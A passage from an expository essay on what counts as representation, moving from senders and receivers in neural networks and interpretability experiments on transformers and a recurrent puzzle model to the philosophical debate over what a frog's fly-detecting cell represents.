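If an experimenter raises unit 1 by one and lowers unit 2 by one, the hidden state becomes (4, 0). The robot's speed stays the same and it turns more sharply, wherever anyone draws the boundary. The boundary determines which states count as messages, and therefore which ones Harvey would call representations, but it does not determine what affects what. An observer who claims that the speed unit uses the difference between the two sides is wrong about the wiring.

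Dividing a network into senders and receivers makes the hidden state's content relative to a receiver, but that alone does not make it relative to an observer. The observer chooses which receiver to consider, and the content then depends on that receiver. Harvey's stronger conclusion also needs his premise that there is little reason to prefer one division over another.

### Whether the receiver needs an interpreter of its own

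The regress that Shea described may seem to return even if someone names a receiver. If the speed unit has to interpret the hidden state, perhaps something has to interpret the speed unit's output.

Slezak (2001), in *Representation*, made this objection to Bechtel's three-part analysis. He traced the mistake to a seventeenth-century dispute between the French philosophers Nicolas Malebranche and Antoine Arnauld. Malebranche held that people perceive things through ideas, which stand between the mind and the world. Arnauld replied that these go-betweens were imaginary. Slezak thought modern theories still model internal states on pictures and sentences, which need an intelligent person to look at or read them. When researchers wrote that a network's information was or was not "immediately readable", he asked, "By whom?" He suspected that they had made themselves the readers without noticing.

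Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, make the same objection to the "cognitive map", the idea that animals find their way using a map in the brain, usually in the hippocampus. A paper map helps a walker who already knows how to use maps. If something in a rat's brain has to read the map in the same way, the theory explains the rat's ability to navigate by assuming a smaller navigator inside it. The title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who remarked that a recipe for a cake cannot include a small cake as an ingredient. Guest and Martin argue that, in practice, scientists use their own understanding of the map in place of an explanation of how the brain reads it.

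This objection is serious for any theory whose receivers have to understand their messages, but the speed unit doesn't understand anything. It adds two numbers, and an engineer could replace it with a junction between two wires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that homunculi do no harm in a theory if each is stupider than the whole it helps to explain and the last ones are simple enough for a machine to replace. Newell's definition of designation stops the regress in the same way, because it requires only a process whose behaviour depends on its input. Harvey also meant his little people as a figure of speech. Labhart (2014), in *ShanghAI Lectures*, lists a 2011 talk by Harvey called "Metaphorical homunculi: we don't really have little men inside our heads". Slezak himself quotes the philosopher Robert Cummins as saying that internal representations do not work by being understood.

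Simple receivers stop the regress, but they do not complete Harvey's formula. If someone replaced the robot's camera with two microphones that happened to produce 3 and 1, the speed unit would still get 4. Nothing about the speed unit makes that number a measure of light rather than sound, so identifying Q and S does not yet identify R, the thing represented. Bechtel would look for R in the purpose for which someone built or selected the mechanism. An experimenter who has only the finished network may be tempted to supply R herself, as Slezak warned.

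### Whether one division can be better than another

Harvey argued that the most popular division of a network, into layers, usually ranks poorly if the most natural divisions are those that the fewest connections cross. In a standard layered network, units connect to units in the next layer but not to others in their own. If one layer of 100 units feeds another of the same size, as many as 10,000 connections cross the boundary, and none run within either layer.

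This shows that researchers who divide networks into layers are not counting connections, but they may have a different reason. When a simple layered network processes an input, each layer depends on the one before it and has no effect on it. Everything that reaches the output has to pass through every layer in turn, so each layer is a point where one stage hands over to the next. If someone cut the same network into left and right halves, each half would depend on the other at almost every step. The network's wiring therefore makes layers a better division for following how it gets from input to output.

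Harvey's premise is more plausible for the networks he wanted people to study, in which connections run in every direction and signals take different lengths of time to arrive. In these networks, messages go both ways and no part comes first. He pointed out that brains are like this too. The relay station between the eye and the visual cortex receives far more fibres from the cortex than from the retina. He borrowed the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between problems that can be split into separate steps and problems solved only by many processes acting at once. In the second kind, the simplest description of the interaction is the interaction itself. Harvey saw no reason to assume that every part of the brain is of the divisible kind. But he also said that experiments should decide whether talk of representations is useful in a particular case, which implies that some divisions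 can turn out better than others.

Bechtel separated the governor's parts because they work on different physical principles. But he also held that any division of a system into parts with their own tasks is a working assumption that may prove false. For example, biochemists first guessed that fermentation proceeds through a series of intermediate reactions. They then tested the guess in two ways, either of which could have counted against it. They looked for traces of the intermediate substances in normal cells, and they checked whether these substances built up when the enzyme for the next step was blocked.

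The units of a neural network mostly follow the same rule, so physical principles won't separate them. But researchers can borrow the biochemists' method. They can remove a supposed receiver, or add one, and see whether a signal still has its effect. (More than one causal description may survive such tests, as a small network later shows.)

### A signal with and without a reader

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran experiments of this kind on a small transformer with the same twelve-layer design as GPT-2. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a direction for every token in its vocabulary, and a closer match gives that token a higher probability of coming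 next. Because layers only add to the list, a signal that enters at one layer remains at later ones, mixed with what other layers have added.

Oskin added a signal in a fixed direction at layer 8, at a tenth of the positions in a text. In one version the direction was random, so that no part of the model had learned to respond to it. In two others it came from the model's activations, and in a fourth from the model's output weights. Oskin also installed a reader, a single unit at layer 10. Oskin set the reader's input weights by running the model with and without the signal and averaging the difference in what reached that layer. A threshold kept the reader inactive where there was no signal. The reader's output weights pushed the model towards a target token unrelated to the text.

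Oskin then compared how strongly the model favoured the target token before and after the edit. A score of 1.0 means no change.

| Reader at layer 10 | Signal at layer 8 | Effect on the target token |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1.0 |
| no | yes | 1.1 |
| yes | yes | 3.5 |

Together, the signal and the reader more than tripled the model's preference for the target. If they had acted independently, their joint effect would have been about 1.1. The model's average error on ordinary text rose slightly, by 0.13 nats from about 3.2 in the unedited model.

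Oskin built the reader to respond to the signal and promote the target, so it is unsurprising that the combination worked. The signal's score on its own is more informative. A working language model contained the signal at layer 8 and in every later layer, but the signal had almost no effect on the target until a unit was added to read it. An experimenter could have decoded the signal with or without that unit. The signal may still have had other effects in the model, because Oskin estimates that even a random direction has nearly half its length within the part of the space that the model uses.

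In this case, the P in Harvey's formula is the added direction, S is the unit at layer 10 and Q is Oskin. It is still hard to find an R, because the signal marks nothing in the text or the world except the positions where Oskin put it.

In a related experiment, Oskin installed an attention head, a component that carries information between positions in a text, and set it to write a random direction wherever the word "did" occurred. A unit two layers later read that direction and promoted the word "good". Where "did" occurred, "good" rose from 920th to 3rd in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Elsewhere it fell slightly, from 1,751st to 1,816th. This experiment fills all four places: the head is Q, the random direction is P, the presence of "did" is R and the later unit is S. Oskin repeated the construction with directions of the other three kinds, and the target reached the same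 median rank each time. As with the traffic light, any signal would work if the receiver was set up for it.

Oskin installed both the sender and the receiver, so we know where the convention between them came from. The result shows that a transformer can contain a sender and a receiver in Harvey's sense, but not that training produces them.

Oskin came closer to that question by using receivers that training had already produced. Unit 2002 at layer 10 promotes the word "around". Oskin took a direction from that unit's input weights and added it to the list at layer 8, which raised "around" from 1,116th to 32nd in rank. When Oskin switched off the unit's output, the same signal moved the word only from 981st to 869th, so about 90 percent of the improvement in rank had gone through that one unit. The average over twelve units was 86 percent. Oskin had chosen units whose output clearly favoured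 a single token, so the figure may be lower for units in general.

### Reading a link in the receiver's coordinates

In all these experiments, Oskin supplied the signal. To test whether the model's own components send signals to each other, Oskin compared what earlier components write with what later ones respond to. The result depended on how Oskin described the two.

A component's output can be described by the tokens it would promote if that output went straight to the end of the model. Oskin described the writers this way and the readers in terms of their own layer, and found a correlation of −0.02, which suggests no link. When Oskin described both in the coordinates of the reader's layer, the same pairs had a modest correlation of 0.28 and beat a random control in 76 percent of cases. Oskin points out that a null result produced by the wrong coordinates looks exactly like a real one.

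The robot with the reversed sign shows how this can happen. Its hidden units held (3, −1), and an observer who used the old code got the wrong answer even though the link to the wheels worked perfectly. In a transformer, the code changes from layer to layer. To find a layer's coordinates, Oskin put each of several hundred common tokens in the same position in a set of texts and averaged what reached that layer. The averages show what input each token typically gives the units there. Oskin then used a unit's input weights to predict which eight tokens would drive it hardest. The predictions scored 58.9 percent for agreement with the actual top tokens when made in the layer's own coordinates, but only 7 percent when made in the coordinates of the model's final output, where chance was 1.6 percent. But the method works only for the strongest few tokens. When Oskin used it to predict the top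 256 tokens out of 512, it did worse than chance.

These results support Harvey's demand that people name S. An experimenter who leaves it out may look for a signal in the wrong code and conclude that there isn't one. The results also count against the idea that naming S is only a matter of how an observer chooses to describe the network, because Oskin's choice between the two sets of coordinates did not determine which one would reveal the link.

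The experimenter still decides how large a receiver is. Each attention head in this model consists of 64 channels, and Oskin usually counted each channel as a component. By that count, 53 components typically carried 90 percent of a prediction, and attention accounted for 27 percent of it. When Oskin counted whole heads instead, the number of components fell to 24 and attention's share rose to 45 percent. A small part of the model accounted for most of a prediction under either count, but the two lists of senders and receivers would be quite different.

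Oskin's experiment identifies unit 2002 as a receiver and shows that it promotes "around", but it also leaves the content of the unit's input unknown, because Oskin supplied the signal that drove it. To say what that input represents when the model reads ordinary text, someone would have to find out which components normally drive the unit and what in the text they respond to.

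## An evolved agent explained in two ways

Oskin could follow a signal from sender to receiver, but usually had to supply the signal. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, and his colleagues study networks small enough to follow unit by unit as they respond to a simulated world. The networks control agents that move left and right while objects fall towards them. One agent had to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

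Like the networks that controlled Harvey's robots, these come from artificial evolution. A program generates many networks with random connection strengths, scores each on the task, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The experimenters choose the task and the scoring, but not what any unit will stand for.

In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams published two analyses of an agent that compares the sizes of two falling objects. The agent only observes the first object. When the second falls, the agent should catch it if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The first object is gone by then, so something has to retain information about its size. Watt's governor could not do this task because it stores nothing.

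The memory can be outside the network. Beer reports in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* that both embodied and disembodied strategies evolve for this task. For example, an agent that could move during the first stage might end up farther to the left when the object was larger, so that its position stores the object's size.

### How a few neurons can store a size

Each simulated neuron in networks of this type follows an equation of the form

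$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the neuron's state, $\tau_i$ sets how slowly it changes, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, $\theta_j$ is a constant, and $I_i$ is the input from the sensors. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A single neuron connected to itself shows how such a network can retain a trace of past input. Suppose the connection has strength 8 and $\theta$ is −4. With no input, the neuron has two attractors. It settles at about 0.17 if it starts below 4 and at about 7.83 if it starts above. An input of 1.5 removes the lower attractor, and the neuron moves towards 9.47 wherever it started. When the input stops, the neuron falls back only to 7.83, so a neuron that started at 0.17 stays in a different state because of the earlier input.

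### Two analyses of the same agent

In one analysis, Beer and Williams measured the mutual information between a neuron's state and an object's size. Mutual information is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the size. If there are four equally likely sizes, someone who knows nothing else has two bits of uncertainty. A neuron that ends the first stage at a different level for each size carries two bits of information about size. A neuron that ends high for the two larger sizes and low for the two smaller ones carries one bit.

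Beer and Williams traced how information about the first object's size moved through the network and located the neurons that still held it when the first stage ended. They then looked for information about which object was larger. The agent could not have this information until it had sensed both objects.

Mutual information depends on the set of trials as well as on the network. An experimenter who always dropped the same first object would measure zero bits in every neuron, although the network would work exactly as before. A large amount of information also does not show that a network is good at its task. *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* compares networks evolved for this size-comparison task with random networks that could not do it, and reports similar amounts of predictive information in both. Predictive information is roughly how much a system's past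 helps predict its future, and some researchers treat it as a sign of adaptation.

The other analysis followed the network's state through individual trials. Early in the second object's fall, the states in all the trials head towards a single attractor. Later there are two attractors, and the trials separate into two bundles, one leading to catching and the other to avoiding. This kind of change in a system's attractors is called a bifurcation. The single neuron above undergoes one when its input passes about 1.07 and its lower attractor vanishes.

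To find these attractors, Beer and Williams treated the agent's sensory input as fixed, worked out where the network would settle, and repeated this for other inputs. They called this a quasistatic approximation. But the input changes continuously as the object falls and the agent moves, so the network may never settle. The table of governor angles relied on the same kind of approximation, with the engine's speed treated as fixed.

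The dynamical analysis of this agent also depends on divisions, although van Gelder contrasted smooth, continuous dynamics with the steps and parts of a computer program. The modeller had to separate the agent from its environment and decide which quantities to hold fixed. If everything varied at once, the agent and its environment would form one large system, and there would be no bifurcation diagram for the agent alone. The modeller doesn't invent the bifurcation, though, because the equations determine how many attractors there are once those choices are made.

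The two analyses agree where they overlap. One neuron carries the most information about relative size when the catching and avoiding trials are farthest apart. According to *Counting with Cilia*, Beer and Williams concluded that the two kinds of description reveal different properties of a system and are often complementary. Beer likewise calls information theory and dynamical systems theory "lenses".

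The dynamical description is still more complete in one sense, as the governor's equation was for Chemero. Anyone who has the equations and the full set of trials can calculate the information, but nobody can recover the equations from the information. However, the trajectory from a single trial does not show what the agent's state would have been after a larger first object. The information analysis compares trials, so it can identify the neurons whose state still depends on the first object's size after the object has gone.

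Harvey's senders and receivers are hard to find here if they have to be different neurons, since the neurons that hold the first object's size may also help to process the second's. It is easier to divide the network by time, so that the network in the first stage is the sender and the same network in the second stage is the receiver. An experimenter could test this by setting the network's state between the two stages to the one that a larger first object would have left. If the agent then caught a second object that it should have avoided, its mistake would concern the size of the first object, which is no longer present.

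### Internal state without representation

Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, warned against calling every such memory a representation. In his experience, people who rejected van Gelder's strict notion of representation tended to end up with one so weak that any internal state counted. He borrowed a counterexample from Beer. The concentrations of chemicals in an industrial distillation column affect what the column produces later, and so the company's performance, but they represent nothing about the company.

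Wheeler's other example was a plant that follows the sun during the day and, about an hour before dawn, turns to face the place where the sun will rise. Two colleagues had told him that the plant must therefore represent the sun. He thought this showed how empty the word "represent" had become, because botanists could explain the movement without it.

The column is a good counterexample to the weak view, but the size-comparison agent has both an internal state and the kind of history that Bechtel's account requires. Selection favoured networks whose response to the second object depended on the size of the first. The plant is harder than the column to dismiss under Bechtel's account. Its timing presumably evolved because it matches the sunrise, and the plant might turn at the wrong hour if flown across several time zones. Bechtel could call that an error about the sun, but Wheeler would probably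 see that implication as a reason to reject the account.

Wheeler also held that behaviour belongs to the agent and its environment together, and that the line between them is partly a matter of choice. In an example he took from Richard Dawkins, a parasite lives first in a freshwater shrimp and then in a muskrat. It acts on the shrimp's nervous system so that the shrimp leaves the mud for the surface, where a muskrat is more likely to eat it. Wheeler suggested that, for some purposes, the shrimp's body falls within the parasite's boundary of control.

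By 2005, in *Friends Reunited?*, Wheeler thought that robotics and representational explanation had become less opposed, but he considered two remaining threats to representational explanation. The first is that much of the work behind intelligent behaviour may happen outside the nervous system, as when an agent stores a size in its position. Wheeler thought that defenders of representation could resist this threat. The second and more serious threat is continuous reciprocal causation, in which each part's contribution depends heavily on the other parts and keeps changing. If a neuron's effect on the agent's movement differs from one moment to the next, it is hard to say what the neuron signals to the rest of the network.

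That danger is real, but recurrence alone does not create it. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, argued that some dynamical explanations, including Beer's account of an earlier agent, describe mechanisms with working parts and may leave room to search for representations. Beer and Williams could say where in the size-comparison agent the information about the first object's size was when the first stage ended.

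Researchers may also fail to find a representation because they examined the wrong vehicle. In *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators*, Di Paolo designed neurons that oscillate quickly around an average that does not depend on their input. Evolution still produced robots that steer towards a light. Their controllers work by altering the pattern of the oscillations, so a probe trained on the average activations could not detect the light.

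### Rules that no state encodes

The size-comparison agent also behaves as if it followed the rule "catch the second object if it is smaller." Its neurons carry information about the first object's size and, later, about how the two sizes compare. None of them has to carry the rule, because the rule can lie in how the connections make one state lead to another.

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applies this idea to language models. It draws on Dennett's distinction between explicit representations, such as a formula in a spreadsheet, and tacit ones, which exist only in how a system is disposed to behave. A chess player probably has some inner representation of the board. But if the player also looked up an inner rule for how knights move, something would still have to apply that rule. At some point the system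 must respond correctly without looking up a further rule, and it may already do so for knights, without any state that encodes how they move.

The essay accepts that many of the features a network uses correspond to directions in its activations, but challenges the assumption that all or nearly all do. If some knowledge is tacit, even a complete catalogue of directions would leave it out.

Probes are especially ill-suited to finding a tacit rule. A probe learns from contrasts, such as the contrast between northern and southern cities. The agent's rule is the same on every trial, so it gives a probe no contrast to learn from, and no activation needs to vary with it.

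In 2007, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved agents for a task whose rule changed. The agents had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and the pairing reversed without warning. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. These agents' states fell into separate clusters and moved between two cycles, depending on which smell currently went with edible food. An experimenter could decode which rule was in force, because the agents had to keep track of it. How they acted on each smell within a cycle could still be tacit.

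### Where the loop closes

Van Gelder's deepest argument depended on coupling, in which each quantity affects the other. Wheeler also mentioned a simpler one-way case, in which one system drives the other.

Influence between a transformer's layers runs one way during a forward pass, the computation that takes a text and produces probabilities for the next token. Layer 3 affects layer 10 but not the reverse, so the coupling argument does not apply here, whether or not it holds for the governor.

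The model forms a feedback loop when it generates text. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again, so layer 10 can affect layer 3, but only through the token. GPT-2 picks from 50,257 tokens, so each choice can carry at most about 15.6 bits back to the input. Only layers after layer 10 can look back at more of what it computed.

A recurrent network feeds its state back in at every step, but earlier states still affect later ones and never the reverse. A recurrent network written out step by step looks like a feedforward network whose layers share their weights. Beer's equations describe continuous change, but a computer solves them in very short time steps. Recurrence makes it harder to assign fixed roles to units, but an experimenter can still ask how the network uses an earlier state to produce a later one.

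### Removing directions from a recurrent network

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested this on a recurrent network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles without writing out its reasoning. The model keeps two states, $z_L$ and $z_H$, each with 512 numbers for every cell of a puzzle's grid. It updates them in turn:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H + x) \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L)$$

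Here $x$ is the puzzle. The two states are coupled because each enters the other's update. In each of 16 rounds, the model updates the low-level state $z_L$ four times and the high-level state $z_H$ twice, then reads an answer from $z_H$. Recurrence matters for this kind of task. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, a simpler recurrent transformer of the same size solved 51.4 percent, while a single-pass transformer solved at most 0.4 percent.

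Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to predict whether the digit in a cell broke a Sudoku rule by appearing twice in its row. After the last round, the probes were right about 88 percent of the time on either state. To test whether the model used this information, they removed each probe's direction from the activations. If $\hat{w}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

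In the example of the four cities, this changes Oslo's activations from (2, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1) and Perth's from (2, 0, 4) to (3, 0, 3). Every city now scores 0, so the hemisphere probe no longer works. In the puzzle model, removing the probe directions had little effect on the answers, and no more than removing random directions did.

This is good evidence that the model does not depend on those particular directions, but weaker evidence that it ignores rule violations. After the edit, Ottawa is at (3, 2, 3) and Lima at (1, 2, 1). Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives 1 for both northern cities, −1 for Lima and 3 for Perth, so a later unit that responded only to values near 1 could still identify the northern cities. A state with 512 numbers can hold far more leftover information of this kind. When Rodrigues and Kang trained the same Sudoku probe several times, the resulting directions had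 an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical directions.

The model may also not need a signal that marks violations. The rule against repeated digits holds in every Sudoku, so the updates could follow it without representing it explicitly, and a probe could still detect violations from a half-finished grid.

Rodrigues and Kang then used sparse autoencoders to look for a small set of important features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy on Sudoku by 3.63 points, while removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. They infer that the computation is spread across the state. But they compared both results with the untouched model, and passing a state through an autoencoder distorts it even when no feature is removed. That distortion could explain much of both losses, especially since almost nine-tenths of the features in the dictionary they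 examined were active less than 0.1 percent of the time or never.

Setting the whole state $z_H$ to zero in every round reduced the share of correct Sudoku cells from 81.8 to 62.5 percent, about the level of the single-pass transformer. In mazes, the share of valid paths fell from 93.5 to 61.0 percent. These drops can't be compared evenly with the effects of removing a probe direction, because zeroing the state removes all 512 numbers for each cell instead of a single direction. They show that the model depends on something in the state, but they don't show what it is.

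Transplanting the state is more informative than setting it to zero, which only removes information. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced $z_H$ in one Sudoku with the $z_H$ from another, the model filled in the grid to suit the other puzzle and even overwrote some of the printed digits. A transplant in the last round cut accuracy by 66.7 points. The model made the errors one would expect if later steps were using the state as a description of the puzzle being solved.

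In mazes, the probe and transplant results disagreed about the two states. Probes predicted whether the model had found a valid path with 95.7 percent accuracy from $z_H$ and 92.1 percent from $z_L$. But from the fifth round on, replacing $z_L$ with another maze's cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing $z_H$ made little difference until the last round.

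## The frog's fly detector

When the puzzle model filled in a grid to suit a different puzzle, it was natural to say that the transplanted state was wrong about the actual grid. That judgement needs a standard for what the state should have been, and neither a probe nor a transplant supplies one. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about where it could come from, and their usual test case is a frog catching flies.

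### What the cell responds to

A frog hunts by sight, but it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. It will leap at almost any moving object of the right size, including a dangled scrap of meat. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded signals in single fibres of the optic nerve to find out what the eye sends the brain. Physiologists had mostly studied such fibres by switching small spots of light on and off. Lettvin and colleagues wanted to show the frog things it might eat or flee from, so they placed a 14-inch-wide grey metal hemisphere around its eye and used magnets to move shapes over the inner surface.

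They found four main kinds of fibre. The kind they thought most remarkable fires when a small dark object, up to about 3 degrees wide (9 mm on the hemisphere), enters the fibre's patch of the view. When they moved a dark square slightly wider than the patch, the fibre fired if a corner went first but not if a straight edge did.

Lettvin and colleagues also waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre fired strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibre stopped responding. The brightness of the room made little difference. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers" and asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?"

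The recordings show what makes the fibre fire, but not what the frog does with the signal. The frogs lay still on a cork platform under a damp cloth and did not strike at anything. Philosophers who debate the case assume that this signal, or a later one that depends on it, triggers the strike.

### The disjunction problem

The signal might represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving shape. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed in 1987 why looking at the signal's causes can't settle which. If a state represents whatever causes states of its kind, then the frog's cell represents flies or black disks, because both a fly and a black disk on a magnet make it fire. The cell is therefore correct when the disk sets it off, because a fly-or-disk is there. Any other cause that might have counted as a mistake also becomes part of what the cell represents, or its content. Philosophers call this the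 disjunction problem, because the content turns into a list joined by "or".

Counting only what causes the state in good conditions accounts for some errors. Someone who glimpses a crumpled paper bag and takes it for a cat would see a bag if they looked properly. But this restriction doesn't account for the frog's error, because the disk fools the frog even in bright light and in full view. It is also hard to say which conditions are good without already assuming what the state is about.

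The cell's firing also has a chain of causes. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image drives the cell, so the fly, the light and the image are each candidates for the content. The image does not determine the object's size, because a 3 mm disk on the hemisphere and a 40 cm crow 23 metres away each span about one degree of the frog's view.

A probe would not show whether the cell represents flies or small dark moving things. In a pond where most such things are flies, an experimenter could decode either label from the cell with similar accuracy, and she would have to choose between them.

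### What the signal is for

Fred Dretske's answer was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He defined indication strictly: a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ only if

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

as long as certain background conditions hold. A doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If squirrels start pressing the buttons, it no longer does. Indication therefore cannot be wrong, but a function can go unperformed. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping is what earlier hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them. In the same way, a state that evolution recruited to indicate flies would still have that job when a disk sets it off.

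Dretske then found a case that his theory could not settle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free mud where they live. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but the magnets worked correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

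Dretske first responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes could replace that thing as what the signal represents. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so the list is fixed after all. Dretske later stopped requiring this ability for merely having content. His strict definition also implies that the frog's signal never fired at a drifting seed while evolution was recruiting it, because one false alarm would bring the probability below 1.

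Ruth Millikan avoided this difficulty by starting from the system that uses the signal, which in the frog is the one that aims and fires the tongue. Evolution preserved that system because it fed the frog often enough, and it could do so only when there was food where the frog snapped. For Millikan, that condition is the signal's content, so the signal means "there is frog food here." It could have this content even if it were wrong nine times out of ten, as long as the occasional meal made up for the wasted snaps.

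This makes the content depend on a user. If the same cells had instead made frogs dive, and diving had saved their ancestors from a small dark biting insect, the same firing would have meant danger. As with the monkeys' calls, the content does not depend on an observer, so "bug perceiver" could have been the wrong name for the cell. It doesn't depend on a designer either. Bechtel needed Watt's intentions to explain what the governor's arms were for, but the frog's cells have their function because they helped its ancestors eat.

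### Rival functions from one history

Fodor objected that evolution does not determine whether the frog's detector represents flies or small dark moving things. If nearly all the small dark moving things in the frog's pond are flies, a frog that snaps at them will usually be snapping at a fly, and the habit is equally useful under both descriptions. If people can describe the detector's function either way, what it represents depends on the description they choose.

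The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts have always made a sound as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so only pumping is the heart's function. This reasoning excludes many side effects from a trait's function. But the frog got food *by* responding to something small, dark and moving, and the food then helped it survive, so both steps explain why frogs have the cell.

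Karen Neander chose the earlier step. The frog's visual system cannot detect nutrition, she argued, so evolution could not have selected it for responding to nutrition. It selected the system for responding to a visible pattern, and the signal represents that pattern. The rival contents lead to different verdicts on the same strike:

| The frog strikes at | Whatever causes the signal | Fly | Frog food | Small dark moving thing |
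|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | right | right | right | right |
| an edible beetle | right | wrong | right | right |
| a black disk on a magnet | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| an experimenter's hand | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The last row describes a real case. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, strike at hands and even at their own limbs. Neander's account therefore still allows for error, although the frog's response to the disk no longer counts as one.

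Each account has a problem. Millikan's may make the content too detailed. A strike also failed to help a frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, so the content might have to be "uninfected food, with no crow around". Neander's account avoids this, because the frog's eye doesn't respond to infection. But it has trouble explaining how an animal could represent anything beyond how things appear. Millikan asks how a tortoise could ever think of something as food if its states can represent only what causes them.

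Paul Pietroski illustrated the disagreement with an imaginary animal, the kimu. The kimu have a mutation that makes them enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see it. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu means roughly that there are fewer snorf this way. Millikan accepts this conclusion, but Pietroski found it absurd because a kimu that had never seen a snorf would happily run into a crowd of them to see a red flag.

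The history rules out many candidate contents, but Fodor has a point about those that remain. Neander defends her choice partly because it fits the way neuroscientists explain vision, which starts with visible features. Others prefer "food" because it better explains the frog's behavior. Both relations exist independently of scientists, but scientists may be choosing which one to call the content. Anyone who studies only the optic nerve has good reason to prefer Neander's answer, because the signal there does not distinguish a fly from a disk.

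### Error that the frog can detect

Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, objects to the way scientists usually describe the frog. They notice that patterns of activity in its retina correspond to patterns of light, and conclude that the activity represents the light. But the frog has only the activity, so it cannot compare the activity with the light. Bickhard calls this "observer semantics", because the correspondence provides content only for an observer who can see both the activity and the light. He grants that the correspondence can help explain how frogs survive, but denies that it explains what anything means to the frog.

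Bickhard therefore requires that a system be able to detect its own errors, as well as make them. In his own theory, a simple representation is an indication that some interaction is possible, such as snapping and swallowing. If the frog snaps and cannot swallow what it catches, the indication is false for the frog, whether or not a scientist is watching.

Bickhard's standard changes which of the frog's strikes count as mistakes. A frog that spits out a pellet has discovered an error. If it swallows the pellet as smoothly as it would a fly, the strike is not a mistake, even though the pellet isn't food, because the frog has caught and swallowed something, as its state indicated. The standard also excludes the governor, because no part of the engine can detect that anything has gone wrong when the gear comes loose and the arms drop.

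Bickhard's demand that an organism be able to detect its own errors may be too strong for some ordinary signals. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn others, which then dive for cover. A beaver that dives at once may have no way of finding out whether there was a predator. Millikan can still call the warning false if there was none. Bickhard would have to find some later interaction that could expose the mistake, or deny that the warning was false for the beaver.

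Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a similar standard, under which a system's own organisation must recognise the failure, but applies it only to the demanding kind of representation that supports reasoning. Wu also argues that theories based on function start too late. Dretske's learning period, for example, explains how a state acquires a function only in a system that can already use the state. This objection seems right about Dretske, but it may be weaker against Millikan, because in her theory the systems that use representations need not be cognitive. Evolution could have favoured a crude snapping reflex before anything in the animal represented anything.

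### A frog without ancestors

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. A frog produced the same way would snap at flies and disks exactly as its double does. But it would have no ancestors, so if functions come only from evolution, its cell would have no function and could not misrepresent a disk.

Davidson accepted that such a creature would have no thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls those who disagree "Swampman intuitionists". They hold that a duplicate of a normal person would also have thoughts, and that any theory that denies this is mistaken.

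Their intuition matters to experimenters because no recording, probe or intervention could tell the two frogs apart. If a cell's history determines what it represents, someone who has only the finished brain lacks part of the evidence. A defender of the historical view can reply that the two cells differ in one way that needs explaining. The ordinary frog has its cell because such cells helped its ancestors catch food, while the swamp frog has its cell by luck. This reply does not settle whether that difference should affect what the cell represents now.

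Shea takes a middle position, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) recommends for artificial systems. He agrees that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it once Swampman began to act, get feedback and learn. A neural network has no biological ancestors, but it does have a history of feedback. A copied network keeps that history in the relevant sense because, unlike Swampman, it isn't an accident: the original's training produced its weights.

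### What training selects for

Shea counts three processes that can give behaviour a standard of success: natural selection, contribution to a system's own survival, and learning from feedback. An outcome is a success if earlier outcomes of the same kind helped to establish the behaviour that produced it. Training fits this description better than it fits the usual idea of selection, because it adjusts a single network instead of choosing among many that reproduce. (The philosopher Justin Garson has argued for widening the idea of selection to include cases where some things persist and others don't, without any copying.)

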